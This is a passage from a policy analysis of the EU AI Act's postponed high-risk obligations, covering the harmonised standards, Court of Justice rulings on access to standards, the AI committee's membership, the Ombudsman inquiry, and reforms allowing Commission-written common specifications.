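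The objection to the first deadline is weaker than it looks, because manufacturers may need most of that year to redesign products and book assessments. Guidance published shortly before August 2028 would then arrive too late for many of them. But the Commission may well miss a deadline it considers unrealistic, as it missed the one in February 2026.

### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, in October 2026. The other requested standards were still in development on 21 October, when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline of the Act.

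The quality-management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who approves a design, how staff keep records and how they handle complaints. The CV-screening company can start using it more than 13 months before its duties begin, but the standard does not specify which accuracy measure to use, how to test for bias or how much human control a recruiter needs.

The standard gives the company no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. The parliamentary timeline shows the standard's publication in October but no listing. Even if the standard is listed, the presumption would cover only quality management.

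The new dates are already tight for the remaining standards. If firms need twelve months to prepare, as Kilian and colleagues estimated, they would have to be ready by 2 December 2026 for listed uses. If six months are enough, their lower estimate for a single standard, the committees have until 2 June 2027, minus the months the Commission needs to check the standards before listing them.

The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the committees, without undue delay, for further standards or similar documents that help a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and a product law. Legislators want these to build on AI Act standards that the Official Journal already lists. The experts who are finishing the first set of standards will probably have to work on these too.

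### The case for postponement

The first argument is that a company complying without a standard may have to pay to redo the work when the standard appears. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

It put the savings from the whole proposal at between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Both ranges are €136 million wide, so the uncertainty about the total appears to come entirely from the timetable. Part of the saving is temporary, because a company that delays building a testing system until 2027 still has to pay for it. The lasting savings come from 16 months without running costs and from doing the work once, with a standard, instead of twice.

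The Commission had stronger grounds for thinking its original cost estimates were too low. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost a company no more than €10,000. Niestadt reports that the Commission now thinks several costs could be higher than it first estimated. The industry-backed study by Kilian and colleagues put compliance costs at about €200,000 a year or more for smaller firms.

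Supporters of postponement also argue that enforcement would have been uneven. Some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. A hiring tool sold across the EU might have faced an active regulator in one country and none in another.

Makers of remote biometric identification systems faced a more serious problem than legal uncertainty. They need a notified body while standards are missing, and the authorities were also late in approving notified bodies for AI. If none was available, these companies could not have legally sold a new system. This is the strongest reason for postponement, but it does not apply to the CV-screening company.

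The amendment tries to relieve the shortage for regulated products by letting notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also check the AI in them, if they meet conditions on competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The case against postponement

The main objection to the delay is that people have less protection until the rules apply. A job applicant can still use data-protection and anti-discrimination law, but usually has to suspect that something went wrong before complaining. The AI Act would have required the company to test its hiring tool for bias and keep records before any applicant was rejected. The European consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay, and civil society groups and trade unions had already called on the Commission not to reopen the Act.

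The Commission published an estimate of the savings for businesses but not of the harm to the public. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. The claim about policy options is hard to accept, since the legislators found another option when they replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, or a delay for only some duties.

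A rough version of such a comparison might assume that a qualified applicant who is wrongly rejected loses €5,000 in earnings before finding another job. The estimated savings of €68 million to €204 million would then equal the losses from 13,600 to 40,800 wrongful rejections. Nobody knows whether the Act would have prevented that many in 16 months, and badly enforced early rules might have prevented very few. But hiring is only one of the high-risk uses, and these numbers are small for a labour market the size of the EU's, so the Commission had no basis for assuming that the harm was negligible.

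Legislators also postponed duties that hardly depend on standards. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Organisations that use a listed system to help make decisions about people must generally tell those people. A recruiter can send an applicant this notice without knowing how to measure accuracy. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU started the reporting duties 15 months before the technical requirements, and it could have split the AI duties similarly. The data-protection authorities' suggestion to keep the original date for transparency would have done this in part.

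Legislators also delayed the separate duty to label AI-generated content, but by less than the Commission wanted. The Commission proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on sale until 2 February 2027 to comply, and the final law gave them until 2 December 2026. Belgium supported the amendment but regretted even this delay because of the danger from deepfakes.

Postponement can also reward companies for waiting. A company that spent 2025 preparing for the August 2026 deadline paid for tests and staff that its slower competitors did not yet need. During the eight months between the proposal and the amendment, companies could not be sure whether the original date would hold, and those that counted on a delay saved money. The EU had already postponed its deadlines for radio equipment and medical devices, so companies have some reason to expect it to postpone this one again.

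Some critics of the delay object to the Act itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who wants stricter rules could agree with her on this, because the amendment leaves the accuracy requirement as open to interpretation as before.

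The amendment does not ensure that the standards will be ready in December 2027. The duties will start then even if the committees have not finished, unless legislators amend the Act again. The last amendment took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by late March 2027, before it could know how many standards would be finished by December.

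## 2024–2026: The dispute over who may write European specifications

If the AI standards are late again in 2027, the Commission could write the missing specifications itself instead of proposing another postponement. Standards bodies, companies and legislators disagree about how freely it should be allowed to do this, for AI and many other products. The disagreement intensified after two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on the legal status of harmonised standards.

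### Two rulings

The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin built by James Elliott Construction. Its floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed rock beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can make rock swell. The supplier's contract required rock that met a harmonised standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, since a private organisation had written it.

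In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law. A committee had chosen the wording, but the Commission had requested the standard, had to monitor the work, and gave the text its legal effect by publishing its reference in the Official Journal.

If standards are part of the law, it is hard to justify charging people to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

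The Court of Justice reversed that decision on 5 March 2024. EU rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because, under the rule of law, people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. A parent, for example, might want to check whether a toy meets the safety rules, and a manufacturer may have no practical way to prove compliance except by following the standard. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, which left open who should pay for writing standards that anyone can read for free.

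### The missing international texts

This question matters most to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which depend partly on sales of their standards. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC adopt many ISO and IEC texts as European standards, often with few changes. If the European edition is free, customers elsewhere have little reason to buy the ISO or IEC original.

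Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade board, reported in 2025 that the European standards bodies had offered the Commission no ISO- or IEC-based standards for listing since March 2024. It blamed copyright restrictions and said that ISO and IEC were in litigation with the Commission.

The underlying dispute was still unresolved in 2026. In June, EU negotiators agreed on an emergency power for when international standards bodies do not cooperate. In October, Adach still listed access to standards, and its effect on the use of international standards, among the problems that prompted the reform of the standardisation regulation.

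However, the freeze may have eased for some products. The Commission listed 39 more standards for general medical devices between October 2024 and July 2026, and most European device standards are adopted from international ones. Some of the 39 could have reached the Commission before the ruling, but at least one of the others was probably based on an international standard.

The dispute could also affect AI standards. JTC 21, the European AI committee, was relying on an international draft for its logging standard, so it could finish the standard on time and still be unable to offer it for listing. The CV-screening company would then have a good text to follow but no presumption of conformity.

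### Who sits on the AI committee

The rulings also raised the question of who writes these parts of EU law. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of their AI committee, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, tried to identify the participants itself. It found 143 people, of whom more than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society. These figures appear in the questions reproduced in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

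The Commission replied that the official list had more than 200 names, so the watchdog had missed at least 57 people. They might differ from the ones it found, since an employee of a large company may be easier to trace than a civil servant. If the list had exactly 200 names, the corporate share would be about 36% if none of the missing 57 worked in business and around two-thirds if all of them did. The count alone therefore cannot prove that business had a majority, but the Commission conceded in the same reply that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

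According to the European Commission, however, a later survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent the questionnaire to members in March 2025.

The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant with three technology companies as clients could be corporate in the first count and independent in the second. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. The results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check either explanation. The official membership list would not resolve the question, because it names the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

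Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, while the environmental organisation ECOS appears to follow the work without taking much part in technical discussions. The EU pays for some of this participation. It gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation an average of €366,000, but the money has to cover standards on every subject, not only AI.

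The Commission defends a large role for industry by arguing that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for involving engineers when the committee designs a test for hidden instructions in a CV. It is weaker when the committee decides how large a gap in error rates between older and younger applicants is acceptable, because engineers have no special authority on that question.

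CEN and CENELEC responded to the criticism of secrecy by pointing to a website, a LinkedIn group and the trade unions' newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. They said these efforts to inform the public went beyond what was customary, and noted that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. But their rules keep working documents inside the cooperating organisations, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing other participants' names or employers without consent. The public can therefore learn that a draft on bias exists, but not which company argued for a weaker test.

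### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

The Commission had told the watchdog in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. European Ombudsman Anjinho opened the inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she found the Commission's position hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, which calls for "detailed monitoring" by the Commission. She added that the committee would have to make broad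 discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

The European Commission accepted in its reply of February 2026 that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Their checklist covers, for example, whether another tester could reproduce each test and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices.

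The Commission denied that it had to publish the committee's papers. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It also said it had to withhold these documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The first half of this argument is sound, since an unlisted standard has no special legal effect. The second half assumes that no other public interest could justify disclosure. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho observed that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. Also, if disclosure waits until the listing, a group representing job applicants could read the accuracy standard for free only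 when it was too late to influence it.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. But that objection does not apply to the watchdog's main request, which was to disclose conflicts of interest, because an engineer could name an employer and stay on the committee.

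Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

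The decision is favourable to the Commission, but it does not settle whether the committee is balanced or open enough. The Ombudsman can judge only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions are not binding, but they may have some influence because the EU is rewriting the standardisation regulation and legislators could turn them into legal duties.

### Objections to specifications written by the Commission

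Several organisations that want better standards do not want the Commission to replace them with common specifications. A critic of private standard-setting might still expect the Commission to do better, because it is a public authority and a committee of member states votes on its specifications.

Kommerskollegium objects that common specifications lack the guarantees of consultation and consensus that apply to harmonised standards. It wants clearer safeguards and would allow common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases.

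It also describes a conflict with international trade rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. If the Commission copied an ISO text into a common specification without permission, it could face a copyright claim. If it wrote something different, a manufacturer selling in Europe and Asia might have to test the same product twice.

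The trade objection is weaker for AI than for lifts or helmets. The agreement allows governments to depart from an international standard if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management duty because the standard's goals differ from the Act's, and it could give the same reason for writing a different specification.

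CEN and CENELEC also want common specifications to remain a last resort. They have a financial interest in this, since their national members sell standards and a specification in the Official Journal is free. The German commission KAN, which does not sell standards, is also critical. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* describes how the Commission first introduced common specifications law by law to fill gaps, and has come to treat them as a way to make Europe more competitive. KAN wants a faster system that keeps the principles of the existing one.

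The consumer organisation BEUC is more worried about the power of standards bodies. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asks legislators to make product laws substantive enough to leave the bodies little discretion, and calls for an official check that each new proposal does not delegate lawmaking to them. Parliament and the Council might then have to decide on acceptable error rates for hiring tools themselves. This would be the most democratic solution, but also the hardest to update, because every change would require amending the law.

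The Commission answers that common specifications are an exceptional fallback and that manufacturers remain free to prove compliance in other ways. It also argued in 2025 that the reform of the standardisation regulation would come too late to solve the immediate shortage. It has been more cautious about AI, telling the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use Article 41 but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

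The record supports some of this caution. The Commission took more than three years to produce its first common specification under the 2017 medical-device laws, so wider legal power would not by itself produce specifications quickly. But the complaint about consultation is less convincing now that legislators have added more safeguards to the law.

### Safeguards in two product laws

The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, contains an early version of these safeguards in Article 20. In May 2025, as part of its Omnibus IV package, the Commission proposed giving itself a similar power under sixteen more laws, on products including lifts, radio equipment and protective clothing. Kommerskollegium objected that the proposal's conditions were vague and did not clearly require the Commission to try for a harmonised standard first.

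Parliament's internal market committee tightened the text in February 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026), the committee wanted Parliament to receive timely information about each specification and be able to challenge its content. It also wanted the power to expire when the revised standardisation regulation took effect.

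Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 June 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 26 June. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the agreed text. The table compares Article 20 with the clause for cable cars and other cableways, which creates an ordinary power and a separate emergency power.

| | Machinery Regulation, Article 20 | Omnibus IV, ordinary power | Omnibus IV, emergency power |
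|---|---|---|---|
| When the Commission may act | The standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or not complied with the request, and no listed standard exists or is expected within a reasonable period | The same, and also if the text delivered does not satisfy the legal requirements | International bodies' lack of cooperation blocks the use of their standards, other measures have not helped, and no listed standard exists or is expected; no prior request is needed |
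| Who has a say | An expert group and all relevant stakeholders; member states vote | The same | The same, but the Commission must also justify the emergency in a report and obtain a written opinion from member states |
| When it ends | The Commission repeals the specification when it lists a harmonised standard on the same requirements | The Commission repeals or amends it when it lists such a standard | The same; the Commission must request a standard within six months, and the power itself expires after 48 months |

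Under the agreed text, the Commission can use the ordinary power only after it has requested a standard and not received an adequate one, which answers Sweden's objection about vagueness for that power. The Commission must also consult stakeholders, although "duly consult" could mean anything from a series of workshops to a short online survey. None of the clauses defines a "reasonable period", the phrase that already makes Article 41 of the AI Act hard to apply.

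Parliament's committee got only part of the time limit it wanted, because the 48-month limit applies to the emergency power, while the ordinary power has no end date. Parliament can object to a specification but cannot force the Commission to change it.

The emergency power is a direct response to the dispute with ISO and IEC. It lets the Commission skip the request to CEN and CENELEC, which would be pointless if those bodies could not use the international text they needed. But it does not give the Commission a licence to copy that text, so officials would have to negotiate a licence or write their own version. The power also gives ISO and IEC a reason to compromise, since they would lose influence over European products if the Commission got used to working without them.

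The negotiators also anticipated that the Commission might hire outsiders to help draft the specifications. A recital says the Commission should publish all relevant information about these contractors in good time. This would tell the public more about the drafters than JTC 21 does, but the duty does not appear in the cableways article itself, so it would be harder to enforce.

### The proposal of October 2026

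On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the standardisation regulation. EUbusiness lists several changes that would give companies something to follow before a full standard is ready.

The Commission would let firms use a standards committee's interim outputs to support a claim of conformity. Committees often agree on part of a subject long before they finish the whole. For instance, the AI committee might agree on how to test a CV-screening tool for hidden instructions while still debating minimum accuracy. It could publish the test as a technical specification, which needs fewer rounds of approval than a full standard. A firm could then use the test as evidence that it meets one of its duties and rely on its own judgement for the rest.

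This would shorten the wait for small firms in particular. Davide Galli, the president of SMEunited, said that citing technical specifications could give them a presumption of conformity sooner, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). But the committee may change its mind, and a firm that built its testing around the interim text might have to redo the work. A committee under pressure might also publish an interim text to avoid a difficult vote. CEN and CENELEC faced a similar objection when they let the AI committee skip its final vote in 2025.

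The proposal would also allow more use of technical specifications written by organisations outside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and let such organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Much of the best technical work in software happens in industry consortia and open-source communities, so Adach, whose organisation promotes open technology, expects them to benefit significantly. The FDA takes a comparable shortcut when it recognises private standards.

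Adopting outside texts saves time but weakens legitimacy, because a consortium may consist entirely of companies that can afford the membership fee, and an open-source project may have no procedure for hearing trade unions or patients. The Commission promises conditions and safeguards for outside texts, and these would have to cover who took part as well as technical quality. Three small-business organisations fear that relying on newly designated bodies, or using common specifications as more than a strict last resort, would fragment the system. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats their call for stronger representation of small firms.

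The proposal would keep common specifications as a "targeted fallback". Its main changes to consultation would strengthen the standards bodies' duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. It also contains new transparency requirements, so Parliament and the Council could use it to act on the Ombudsman's suggestions.

The Commission would put a right to free access in the regulation and set up online repositories for the standards. People would no longer have to file individual requests, but somebody would have to replace the lost sales revenue. The small-business organisations worry that the money will come out of the budget that pays for their experts, which would leave small firms with less influence over the content of standards they could read for free.

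### From six years to four

The process takes six years from the drafting of the request to the listing of the standard in the Official Journal, and the Commission hopes to cut this to four. The median of 28.5 months that Kilian and colleagues cite is shorter because it covers only the time from the request to the finished standard.

The committees' drafting takes only about half of the six years. If the whole reduction had to come from drafting, the committees would have to finish in about one year, which is hardly plausible for a group that works by consensus. Stricter deadlines for the committees will therefore not be enough unless the Commission also handles requests and listings faster.

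A difference of two years could decide whether the AI standards are ready before the duties for hiring tools begin. The Commission had a draft of its request for the standards in December 2022. If they took the average 6.1 years from then, the Official Journal would list them in January 2029, 13 months after the postponed duties begin. If they took four years, it would list them in December 2026, a year before the duties begin. The comparison is rough because the average includes simple revisions as well as standards on entirely new subjects, and AI is a new subject.

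The reform will probably come too late to help with the first AI standards. Negotiators took almost 13 months to agree on Omnibus IV, which made narrower changes. At the same pace, they would agree on the new regulation in late October 2027, about five weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin. The regulation would then need formal adoption before anyone could use its shortcuts.
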